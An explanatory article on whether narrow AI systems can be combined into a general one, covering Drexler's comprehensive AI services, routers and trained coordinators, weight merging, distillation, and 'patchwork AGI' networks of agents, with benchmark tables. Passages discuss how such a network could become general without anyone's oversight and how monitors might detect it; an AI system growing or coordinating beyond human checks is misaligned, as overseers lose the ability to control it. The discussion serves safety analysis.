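# Can narrow AI systems be combined into one general system, and would that change the risks?

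## The argument, and what "narrow", "general" and "merge" mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many kinds of task they can do. A narrow system performs one task or a small family of tasks: a chess engine plays chess, and a weather model forecasts the weather. A general system performs a wide range of tasks, including tasks that nobody built it for. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) lies at the far end of that range and means a system able to do roughly all the cognitive tasks people can do, though definitions differ. An old argument leads from narrow systems to general ones. If engineers joined enough narrow systems together, it goes, they would have a system that does nearly everything, and people would find it harder to control than any of its parts. The argument needs four premises:

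1. For each task there is, or will be, a narrow system that does it. "When one general model replaces specialists, and when it does not" tests this premise.
2. Engineers can join such systems. Four sections test this, one for each way of joining: "A coordinator that sends each task to a specialist", "Networks of agents with no designed centre", "Merging the weights of several models" and "Training one model from several specialist teachers".
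3. The joined system is general. The test comes in "How generality is measured and how far it has advanced".
4. A general system brings dangers that its parts did not. See "Which dangers need generality and which do not" and "Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole".

The argument depends on what "joined" means. It holds only if the kind of joining that engineers can do also produces generality. Linking two programs so that each gets the tasks it suits is easy, but the result may not count as general. Blending two programs into one network might produce something more, but this is hard when they have as little in common as a chess engine and a chatbot. Accepting that linking works does not commit someone to any claim about blending.

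The premise about danger needs support too. *In order to prepare for the impact of AI* (Baum, 2018) states that narrow AI may outperform people at select tasks but "remains under human control", whereas AGI could outpace human thinking. It gives no argument that narrowness keeps a system under control, and some cases are hard to reconcile with that claim. *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity* (Bundy, 2017) points to the "flash crash" of 2010, which showed how exposed society is when secret, competing and very fast programs, none of them general, run a financial system.

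### Models, systems and agents

A model is the component of an AI system that turns an input into an output. Almost every leading model today is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units that pass numbers from one layer to the next. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and the weights determine what the model does. To set the weights, developers train the network. They run an example through it, and an algorithm measures how far the output was from the right one, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough examples, errors become rare.

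A modern chess engine such as Stockfish contains a small network of this kind. The network takes in a position and estimates which side is winning. A hand-written search program works through possible moves and uses the network to score the positions they lead to. The network's weights hold information only about chess.

The network behind a chatbot takes in text and predicts what comes next, one fragment at a time, and its training text covers nearly every subject that people write about. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pre-training, developers produce a base model by feeding it billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine it with examples of the answers they want, or with rewards for good outputs and penalties for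 bad ones. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so reusing a base model saves money. Further training on radiological images produces a specialist in radiology, and further training on program code produces a specialist in programming. A specialist in this sense is any component that is stronger in one domain than in others, and it need not be narrow.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI system as one or more models together with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system containing several models of different sizes, a chat window and access to the web. A combined system is any system made from two or more AI systems, whether they stay separate or become one model. This definition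 already covers ChatGPT if we read it slightly loosely.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or using websites. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that agents work with little or no human oversight and can delegate tasks to other agents. For example, a chatbot asked about flights writes a paragraph, while an agent can compare the fares, fill in the form and pay. An agent can also run the chess engine Stockfish when it needs a chess move, and a language model that does this is about the smallest combined system possible.

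### The leading systems are already general

The argument's vocabulary comes from a time when AI systems were narrow. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955 for machines that would think, learn and reason as people do, but over the following decades the field turned to solving one type of problem at a time, as *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) recounts. In 2002 Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and Peter Voss coined "artificial general intelligence" for the title of a book meant to revive the original aim. The classic example of a narrow system was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) pointed out in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* that Deep Blue could not turn to any other problem without substantial reprogramming by people. They saw the same limitation in Watson, IBM's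 champion quiz program, and compared adapting it to a new field to performing brain surgery on a person each time a new sort of task came up.

In 2018 Baum wrote that most AI was narrow, and gave AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that had mastered Go, chess and shogi, as an example of a comparatively general system. But the best-known models of late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, all work across many fields. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, before release, one underlying model helped engineers through software migrations that had been infeasible, designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, and in 30 hours put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

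A general system need not be equally good at everything. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked recent models on a benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven domains, including chip design, law, biology and finance. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but still called the model bad at software engineering. A general system also need not be AGI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research institute Epoch AI's own work, and none of them met the institute's standard for employees.

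Narrow systems are also still in use. Chess players use Stockfish, email providers run spam filters, and chatbots often come with a separate filter that blocks harmful content. Some systems are hard to classify. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of biological molecules, which sounds narrow, but Bengio and colleagues count it as general-purpose because people can adapt models of this type to various tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact or where small molecules will bind to them. Narrowness is a matter of degree and depends partly on how finely one divides up the tasks.

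Engineers who want a general system in 2026 therefore do not have to assemble it from narrow parts. The more important practical question is what they gain and risk by combining systems when some or all of them are already general.

### Four ways of combining, and one that combines nothing

The same two components can be combined into quite different systems. *Tumbug* (2024) illustrates this with a researcher named Wang's distinction between hybrid, integrated and unified designs. For example, an expert system, which reasons from rules that people wrote, could be combined with a neural network in any of these ways. In a hybrid design, a main program calls whichever of the two it needs. In an integrated design, the expert system conducts a search and the network supplies the rules of thumb that guide it, which is roughly how a modern chess engine works. In a unified design, artificial neurons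 carry out the rules themselves. People who talk about "merging" current AI systems may mean any of four processes.

One way to combine narrow systems is to add a coordinator that splits a job, sends each piece to a specialist and assembles the results. The specialists remain separate programs that an engineer can test or replace one at a time. *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* (Gu, 2024) gives the example of a request for a history of the German national flag with text, images and video. A language model breaks the request into parts, assigns them to three generators and arranges their outputs in a logical order. Eric Drexler's services model applies the same idea to AI as a whole.

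Agents can also trade tasks in an open network that nobody designed as a unit. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, describe agents with complementary skills that pass each task to the agent with the greatest skill or the right tools. An agent that lacked a skill might buy it from another. The network could then have a general ability that no single agent has, which they call patchwork AGI. Unlike a coordinator, which has an owner who knows what it is for, such a network might become general without anyone noticing right away.

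In weight merging, engineers compute one new set of weights from those of several models, in the simplest case by averaging them. If a connection has strength *a* in one model and *b* in the other, it gets strength (*a* + *b*)/2 in the new one. This makes sense only when the connections correspond, as they do in two specialists made from the same base model. Stockfish and a chatbot have networks of different shapes, so their weights can't be averaged. When the method applies, it produces a single model with no separate parts to inspect.

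The fourth process is distillation, in which developers train one model, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. When they use several specialists as teachers, developers hope the student will learn something from each. The student can learn from outputs alone, so teacher and student may have completely different designs. A chatbot could in principle learn from Stockfish's moves, which would be impossible by averaging weights. Distillation can also require little data. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading ones.

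Training one broad model from the start, which Gu calls the unified strategy, does not combine systems. The request about the German flag goes to one model, which produces both the text and the pictures. Bengio and colleagues attribute the breadth of general-purpose systems to their large and diverse training data. So when someone cites a capable general model as proof that combining narrow systems works, broad training is another possible explanation, and for the leading models it is usually the better one.

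### Coverage and integration

Suppose engineers have collected a large set of narrow AI systems. Coverage is the share of tasks for which at least one of them is good enough. Integration is the ability to use several skills together on one problem, so that each informs the others. A collection can have high coverage without any integration. Bundy, writing in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, raised this objection to a "Big Switch" that directs each task to the right narrow program. He wrote that the approach was generally thought inadequate because it does not integrate the several cognitive processes that people routinely use. A switch connected to Deep Blue and a self-driving car can play chess and drive, but it cannot use what one program computes to help solve the other's problem.

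Five years earlier, Adams and colleagues had discussed the same device as a way to game an examination. If the test for AGI is a long list of tasks, a developer can pass it with one small program per task and a "simplistic harness" to hold them together. One of the tests they discussed is much harder to game. It comes from Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, who doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Suppose the householder points and says that the coffee is in that cabinet over there. Speech recognition gives the robot the words, and vision shows it an arm and a row of cabinets, but it has to combine the two to identify the right cabinet. Pouring from an unfamiliar pot into an unfamiliar cup may require movement and a grasp of physics to correct each other continuously. The robot also has to find the problems as well as solve them, because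 nobody tells it which task comes next, so a switch would have no labelled task to act on.

The premise that each task has, or will have, its own narrow system is hard to maintain when tasks combine skills. Twenty skills form 190 pairs, and more than a million combinations of two or more. Most of those combinations never come up in practice, but nobody can list in advance the ones that will, and building a narrow program for every combination is not feasible. *Challenges for artificial cognitive systems* (2025) also warns that adding a new ability to a cognitive system may require some reorganisation of what is already there, whereas engineers like to add one without redesigning the rest.

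The objection is a good one against a pure switch, though Bundy reported a common opinion in the field rather than an experiment. It is weaker against a coordinator that passes one specialist's output to the next and changes the plan when something fails. It may not apply at all to weight merging or distillation, which put the skills inside one network where they can, at least in principle, interact. Adams and colleagues did not rule out even the switch, noting that it might choose among programs that can each learn a good deal.

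Bundy's forecast has held up less well than his objection. He expected a "coalition of systems", each automating one narrow task, with people coordinating them. When a reader, Myriam Abramson, wrote that she could imagine general intelligence arising throughout communication networks and household devices, he replied that AGI still looked distant and that it is too easy to extrapolate from a spectacular success in a narrow area. Less than ten years later, single models work across most of the areas he treated as separate.

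Switches are in everyday use, but not to make narrow programs general. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one meant to prevent misuse. When a user asks Fable 5 about certain sensitive topics, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, gives the answer. Both models are already general. Using a switch to combine narrow programs into a general system is also difficult because the switch has to recognise what kind of task has arrived. A list of keywords might be enough for twenty fixed tasks, but if people can ask anything, the switch must be able to interpret nearly any request. In the designs that Gu surveys, a large language model does that job, so much of the generality is in the coordinator even before any specialists are attached.

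## A coordinator that sends each task to a specialist

The "Big Switch" that Bundy criticised can only hand a task to a program that already exists. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) proposed a version that adds to its own stock of programs, which he called comprehensive AI services. A service is an AI system that performs a bounded task, such as translating a text, with bounded resources. Drexler expected developers to keep building services, and to automate more and more of their own research, until the services covered nearly everything people want done, including building new services.

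Drexler's case for specialists starts from human organisations. A chemical company needs organic chemists, accountants, mechanical engineers and people who look after customers. They can train separately because their subjects hardly depend on one another, and in Drexler's view, coordinating them takes little of the knowledge that each job requires. He also pointed to a translation network from 2017, in which a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small subnetworks. The subnetworks started out alike and specialised during training. This example is better evidence for specialisation than for combining separately built systems, because developers trained the managing component and the subnetworks together as one model.

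### Matching a task to a service

A coordinator needs a way to find the right service for each task. Neural networks usually represent things such as images, sentences or products as lists of numbers called vectors. Each vector gives a position in a space with tens to thousands of dimensions, and training puts similar things close together. Drexler proposed putting tasks and services into the same space and sending each task to the nearest service. A task's position would reflect features such as whether it involves vision or language, whether the scene is a city or the surface of Mars, and how fast the answer has to come.

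The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity. For two vectors *t* and *s* it is

*t* · *s* / (|*t*| |*s*|),

which is the cosine of the angle between them. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. If both vectors have length 1, the calculation reduces to multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. Take three services, A, B and C, in a space with only two dimensions:

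| | A (1, 0) | B (0, 1) | C (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Task (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.60 | 0.80 | 0.28 |

The coordinator sends the first task to C, which scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The best available service for the second task is B, which scores 0.80. If the coordinator requires at least 0.90, the second task falls in a gap that no available service covers.

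A task that falls in a gap goes to a service that builds other services. Suppose it builds service D at (−0.6, 0.8). The first customer has to wait and pay for the training, but D can immediately take a similar later task, say at (−0.8, 0.6), with a similarity of 0.96. Drexler pictured ordinary services as tiles on a floor and a service-builder as one very large, slow tile underneath. If the service-builder also fails, the task drops to a deeper level, where AI research services look for new network designs, training methods and data.

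The people who build the services do much of the work in this model, because each service covers only a small share of possible tasks. A threshold of 0.90 allows an angle of about 26 degrees on either side, so one service covers 14% of the circle, and A, B and C together cover 39%. On the surface of a sphere, one service with the same threshold covers only 5%, and the share keeps shrinking as dimensions are added. If tasks were spread evenly through a space with hundreds of dimensions, no practical number of narrow services would come close to covering it. Real tasks cluster, which makes them easier to cover, but unusual ones would still often fall in the gaps between services.

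Searching the space is easier than making the distances in it meaningful. Drexler cited an algorithm that the retailer Alibaba was using to recommend products, which finds the 100 nearest neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds. But a similarity of 0.96 does not mean that C has a 96% chance of success. Drexler suggested training the positions on records of how well each service had done each task, so that distance would predict performance. There are no such records for a really new kind of task.

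### Why Drexler calls the whole general

Drexler defined general intelligence as a capacity to learn and apply an indefinitely broad range of knowledge and abilities, including engineering design, scientific inquiry and long-term planning. A collection that can develop and apply an indefinitely broad range of services has that capacity, so in his words it "constitutes general artificial intelligence". It need not be a single agent. Each service has its own bounded task, services can compete with or criticise one another, and no component has to pursue a goal on behalf of the whole. (Whether such a collection might act like a goal-directed agent anyway is a matter for "Which dangers need generality and which do not".)

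The conclusion follows almost directly from the definition, but people dispute whether such a collection could exist without a component that is already general. The service-builder is an obvious candidate, since it has to understand any task well enough to train a service for it. Drexler answered that AI research also consists of subtasks, such as recommending a network design or selecting an algorithm, which narrower services can divide among themselves. But someone or something still has to split up the work. Although sending each task to its nearest service can cover individual tasks, a job that needs several skills at once, such as making Wozniak's cup of coffee, has no single nearest service.

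### Coordinators in 2025 and 2026

The simplest coordinators now in use are routers, which pick one model for each request. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025 with a router that chose between a quick model and one that reasons at length before answering. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, the choice depended on the type and complexity of the request, the tools it needed and instructions such as "think hard", and the router learned from users' behaviour. Fortune (2025) reported an uproar among users, after which OpenAI said it had fixed faulty routing and brought an older model back for paying customers. In December 2025 the company withdrew the router from free users and $5 subscribers, who got the fastest and cheapest model by default, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. Like the switch in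 Claude Fable 5, this router chose only among models that were already general.

*TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a coordinator that comes close to Drexler's geometry. A small language model with 0.6 billion weights reads the request and anything other models have written about it so far. A final layer of about 10,000 weights compares the small model's internal state, a vector of about a thousand numbers, with one learned direction for each of seven larger models and picks a larger model accordingly. The same layer gives that model one of three roles: a thinker plans, a worker carries out a step, and a verifier accepts the answer or sends it back. The process ends when a verifier accepts the answer or after a fixed number of turns, five in most of the tests.

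Xu and colleagues found that the vectors did separate by task. A simple linear classifier always identified which of four benchmarks a vector came from, though telling programming problems from mathematics problems is not hard. On four other benchmarks, which the coordinator had not trained on, the system matched or beat every model in its pool, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The margins were small. The system scored 76.8% on a set of graduate-level science questions, where Gemini scored 75.3%, and it led by one problem in thirty on the AIME mathematics contest.

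Other coordinators are language models that call tools. A developer gives the model a list of each tool's name, description and inputs. The model writes a request in a fixed format, the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model then chooses the next step. A tool can be a search engine, a program that runs code or another AI model. The descriptions take the place of Drexler's coordinates, and a language model can interpret the description of a tool it has never used.

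A coordinator can also plan. In *E³-Orch*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights to set an intermediate goal, split it into subtasks, note which depend on which, and assign each to another model. Independent subtasks run at the same time, and the coordinator reads the results before setting the next goal. During training, the coordinator learned to send more of the mathematics problems to a cheap, weak model (75% of calls, up from 59%) and more of a simulated household task to an expensive, strong one. Liu and colleagues name Claude Code's agent teams, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and the Agent Swarm in Kimi K2.5 as commercial examples of adaptive coordination.

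Sakana AI, the Japanese company where most of the TRINITY team works, now sells a coordinator too. *Sakana Fugu* describes a language model that answers easy requests alone and assembles a team of other companies' models, or copies of itself, for hard ones. In the company's tests, the larger version, Fugu Ultra, matched Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview on benchmarks in engineering, science and reasoning, although neither model was in its pool. If that result holds up outside benchmarks, a coordinator can raise a group of general models to the level of a stronger one. A coordinator with a pool of interchangeable models also keeps working when one supplier drops out, which may matter to customers because US export controls had recently cut off access to Anthropic's best models.

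### What a coordinator costs and scores

Calling several models can easily cost more than it is worth. *ORCH* (2026) tested a coordinator with fixed rules, which has three models analyse the same multiple-choice question and then merges their analyses. It answered 81.3% of questions correctly, compared with 76.7% for the best single model and 74.0% for a simple vote among the three. The coordinator cost about three times as much as the vote and took about four times as long.

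A trained coordinator can do much better. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion weights, to coordinate. The training rewarded only correct final answers, and rewarded them more if they cost less, came faster and respected the user's stated preferences about tools. The resulting model, Orchestrator-8B, could use web search, a code interpreter, a local document search, models specialised in programming or mathematics, and general models up to GPT-5. The paper compared it with other models on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, on FRAMES, which tests factual reasoning, and on τ²-Bench, which tests the use of software functions.

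| Coordinator | What it could call | HLE (%) | FRAMES (%) | τ²-Bench (%) | Cost (US cents) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | nothing | 3.2 | 24.2 | – | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | basic tools | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | basic tools and other models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 | 18.3 |
| Orchestrator-8B | basic tools and other models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 | 8.2 |
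| GPT-5 | nothing | 23.4 | 66.3 | – | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 | basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5 | basic tools and other models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 | 13.6 |

Cost and time are averages over HLE and FRAMES. Orchestrator-8B beat GPT-5 with basic tools on all three benchmarks at less than a third of the cost, partly because it called GPT-5 only when needed, which was in about 40% of the steps on τ²-Bench. These models are all from 2025 and well behind those of late 2026, so the comparisons between rows matter more than the scores.

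Su and colleagues also tested large models as coordinators of the same mixed pool. Some improved a lot on HLE, with Claude Opus 4.1 rising from 19.8% to 34.6% and Qwen3-235B from 14.0% to 32.8%. But being good at a task evidently doesn't make a model good at deciding when to delegate it, since GPT-5 did worse as a coordinator. It passed most of its work to GPT-5-mini, a weaker model. The untrained Qwen3-8B relied heavily on GPT-5, which made it expensive to run.

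### Does the coordinator have to be general already?

The main objection to this design is that the coordinator would already have to be general. Ngo (2019) wrote in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that combining modules to do well at new tasks seems difficult and "will require a broad understanding of the world". A coordinator has to know what an unfamiliar job involves before it can split it up, and it has to recognize a good result to judge the specialists' work. A system that can do both for any job has most of what people mean by general intelligence, and the specialists only make it faster or more accurate.

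The table's rows with basic tools support Ngo. Both coordinators got the same narrow tools, search and a code interpreter. GPT-5, the more capable coordinator, gained nearly 12 points on HLE from them, while Qwen3-8B gained 1.5.

But when the pool contained general models, Qwen3-8B reached 30.6% without any training in coordination and 37.1% with it. In TRINITY the coordinator is even smaller, and Xu and colleagues wrote that it need not be as capable as the models it directs. It can leave the planning to a thinker and the judging to a verifier, both of which are large general models. When they removed the choice of roles, the score on one mathematics benchmark fell from 88% to 82%. So the coordinator doesn't need general ability itself, as long as it can call on models that have it. This fits Drexler's claim that managing a job takes only a little of the knowledge needed to do it.

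This work does not show that narrow systems can be combined into a general one. The coordinators in TRINITY, ToolOrchestra and *E³-Orch* are all language models trained on broad text, and their pools consist largely of general models too. Performance also depends heavily on which models are in the pool. When Liu and colleagues' coordinator directed models with 7 billion weights, the team scored 7.8% on HLE. GPT-5-mini scored 14.7% without tools or a coordinator, and it beat the team on six of the seven benchmarks. Orchestrator-8B's score on HLE fell from 37.1% to 22.0% when it used a different set of models, which it had not seen in training, though it still did better than the larger coordinators that Su and colleagues tried.

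The half of the objection about judging results has been tested less. All three teams trained their coordinators on problems with known answers or automatic checks, so the training could reward whatever led to a correct result. A new business strategy or an unexplained illness has no known answer to check against. A coordinator might still do well on such problems because the models it calls have good judgement, but we can't tell from these experiments.

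They do not test Drexler's service-builder either, because all three coordinators choose from a pool of specialists that people assembled. A language model that writes and runs a short program to solve a problem does something similar to the service-builder on a small scale, since it makes a narrow tool on demand. But that model is already general, so Ngo's point applies here too.

### The critics and Drexler's reassessment

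Ngo agreed with much of Drexler's view, including that AI services would replace people at most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. He had doubts about what would happen after that. He argued that it is harder to ensure each service is safe on its own as the services become more powerful, but that a combination of weaker services would find it harder to compete with a unified agent.

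He had two reasons for expecting a unified system to outperform separate services. First, many tasks are hard to divide. While writing his comments, he had to keep revising his overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and he could not see how one service would hold that impression while another wrote the essay. Second, people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services turned out to need similar faculties, it would be more efficient to build those once, in one system.

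Hanson (2019), in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, quotes a related objection from Rohin Shah. Shah pointed out that in deep learning for image recognition and language processing, training one network on the whole job had worked better than dividing it into parts designed by people. He expected services to come first, because structured approaches take less computing power, but he expected a single AGI to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one.

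Hanson, an economist, criticized Drexler's critics more than Drexler himself. He thought the disagreement was about how "lumpy" services are, meaning how many tasks are best kept within one system. Firms face the same question when they decide whether to make a part or buy it. They tend to make what needs close coordination with their main decisions or is hard to specify in a contract. Smaller firms are usually more efficient at making the rest, which is why most scholars do not expect unregulated firms to grow without limit. Hanson thought that people worried about AI had ignored this history and overestimated how easy it is to build large software systems without much internal structure.

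The comparison with firms is useful, but it misses what made language models so broad. A firm that moves into law has to hire lawyers, who bring little that helps its chemists. A model trained on both legal and chemical texts uses much of the same network for both, so adding a subject requires few extra resources. This is close to Ngo's point about shared faculties, and later developments support him and Shah on it. But Shah was wrong about the order, because broad single models arrived before anything like a comprehensive set of services, and developers now build their services out of those models.

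In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, Drexler reviewed his report section by section. He had imagined specialised services running on specialised systems, but he acknowledged that one language model could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He had also argued that a single general system would be more complicated to build than a collection of services. He now thought that language models had weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively, and that general agents looked easier to build than he had supposed.

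He kept the rest of the model. Developers still adapt general models to particular tasks with further training or instructions, which makes them cheaper and more reliable in those roles, and he expected the most versatile services to interpret what people want and coordinate other models, much as Fugu does. But he no longer thought that the flat arrangement from 2019, in which each task goes to its nearest service, best matched what developers were building. More stable patterns of delegation, in which models have lasting roles such as planner or critic, seemed to him a better fit.

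## Networks of agents with no designed centre

A patchwork AGI would have no single owner, because different companies would have built its agents for different purposes. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think that general intelligence could appear in such a network before any single agent has it. They count Drexler's services as a forerunner, but a patchwork would not need his service-builder. It would grow because people found it useful to connect agents and pay for their work.

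### How a patchwork could become general

The hypothesis starts from the uneven skills of AI systems. A model may reason at PhD level about a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. Agents that use the same model also differ, because each has its own scaffolding, the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and working procedure. Scaffolding for legal research builds in what lawyers know about that work, which helps the agent do it but may make it worse at other tasks. Tomašev and colleagues expect prices to encourage specialisation too. The most capable model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses pick a cheaper one that is good enough, and suppliers have a reason to offer many specialised agents.

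The paper's example is a financial report. Agent A takes the job and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to find trends in the figures, and A turns the results into a summary. If B can't run code and D can't search, neither could produce the report alone.

A is the coordinator here, so even this patchwork has a centre, though only for as long as the job lasts. On the next job, D might be in charge and might hire an agent that A has never dealt with. Whichever agent is in charge has to understand the job well enough to split it up, so Ngo's objection to Drexler applies again. The example is also already dated, because the leading models of late 2026 can search, read filings, run code and write if given the tools. Four agents like these would therefore differ more in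 what they can access than in their abilities.

Agents can trade skills only if they can find and understand one another. Two open standards help with this. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, gives agents a common way to connect to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in 2025, lets one agent look up what another offers and hand it a task. Connecting 50 agents to 100 tools could take 5,000 pieces of software, one for each pair, but a shared standard reduces that to 150, one for each agent and each tool. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may contribute as much to general ability as improvements in the agents themselves.

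Standards lower transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a supplier, agreeing on the job and checking the result. Suppose an agent can do a subtask itself for 10 cents and a specialist charges 4 cents. The agent will keep the work if transaction costs add 8 cents, but delegate it if they add only 1. While transaction costs stay high, few agents connect and a general patchwork is unlikely. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if these costs fell almost to zero, the network could grow faster than anyone could build safeguards for it. They also see a reason this growth might be delayed, since firms that adopted electricity and computers first spent heavily on reorganising, and their measured productivity dipped before it rose.

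General ability could arrive gradually, as agents with new skills join the network, or suddenly, if someone introduced a coordinator that was much better at matching tasks to the agents already there. *MonoScale* (2026) describes a small example of better matching. Ten agents, one of which could analyse images, had all the tools they needed to answer a question about a scientific paper, but the router gave the work to a text-search agent and the team failed. After a warm-up in which the router learned what each agent could do, it sent the paper's figures to the image agent, and the team succeeded. Answering one question falls far short of general ability, but the team improved without any new agent or tool.

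Some parts of a patchwork could be people. If the agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow expert tasks or physical work, Tomašev and colleagues would still call the result patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense.

### How anyone would notice

Nobody can test an open network of agents the way a developer can test a single model before releasing it, because the agents belong to different firms, new ones keep joining, and each owner sees only the requests that reach its own agents. The network could therefore become general without anyone having decided to build a general system or checked whether one had formed.

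Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching what groups of agents achieve. The main sign would be that groups routinely solve tasks that none of their members can solve alone, across enough cognitive domains to meet a threshold for general intelligence. Monitors could track the hardest tasks that the best groups complete and how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability. They could also map which agents exchange messages, since a stable cluster with heavy traffic might be working as a persistent core. There may be no clear moment of arrival, in which case monitors would have to follow trends rather than wait for the network to cross a line. (How anyone would get access to the necessary records is part of "Testing, containing and regulating a combined system".)

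The main sign is hard to check because a monitor has to know what each member could have done alone. In 2026 OpenAI used groups of agents to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, for a fluid under an outside force, have solutions that blow up in finite time. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), the group that found the proof had roughly ten thousand agents running at once, but nobody tried the problem with a single agent. So even a company that controls the whole network may not know whether the network has an ability that its members lack. Researchers, not the agents, organised the work by choosing which version of the problem each group worked on, moving agents between problems and passing insights between groups.

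### When several agents beat one

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) did make the comparison with a single agent. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, alone and in small teams, for a total of 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. Every agent in a team used the same model, and the teams had the same tools and total computing budget as the single agent. In some teams a coordinator directed the others. In others the agents debated as peers until they reached a consensus. These are the average success rates on five of the benchmarks:

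| Task | One agent (%) | Peers (%) | Team with a coordinator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 60.9 | 63.1 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 66.4 | 62.1 |
| Web research | 31.8 | 34.7 | 31.9 |
| Fixing software | 52.2 | 49.4 | 50.6 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | 33.2 | 28.2 |

The largest gain was in financial analysis, which is nearly the job in Tomašev and colleagues' example. One agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, without waiting for each other. The Minecraft tasks are different because each step depends on the one before. To make a wall of diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. In a team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third did the crafting. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages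 used up budget that the agents needed for reasoning.

The type of task mattered much more than whether the team had a centre. Peers beat coordinated teams on three of the five benchmarks and lost on two, mostly by small margins. This mildly supports the patchwork hypothesis, though a few copies of one model debating under fixed rules are much more controlled than an open network. Agents that worked separately without communicating did worst, averaging 37.0% over all the tests, compared with 46.6% for a single agent.

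*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares teams like these to networks of computers. Engineers estimate how much faster a network can finish a job with Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of the job can run in parallel, *n* agents finish it

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

times as fast as one. When 90% can run in parallel, ten agents are 5.3 times as fast, and no number of agents is more than ten times as fast. When only 20% can, ten agents are 1.2 times as fast. The formula ignores the time that agents spend on messages, so a real team gains less.

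Messages also cost money. Kim and colleagues found that teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, to match a single agent's performance. Measured by failed tasks, the teams' error rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. They also report that separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times and coordinated ones 4.4 times, but those figures estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures caused.

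From these results Kim and colleagues derived a rule of thumb that adding agents helps when a single agent succeeds on less than about 45% of tasks, and hurts when it succeeds on more. If this is right, teams lose their advantage on any given task as the models improve, and a patchwork would be most useful for tasks just beyond the reach of its members. But the rule is shaky. In the statistical model, adding agents has a small positive effect (coefficient 0.040) and a negative effect that grows with the single agent's success (coefficient −0.236), and the two cancel out at 45%. The 95% interval for the positive coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be well above or below that. On the sixth benchmark, which covers command-line tasks, a single agent succeeded only 34.4% of the time, so the rule predicts that adding agents would help, but adding a coordinator lowered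 the success rate to 27.8%.

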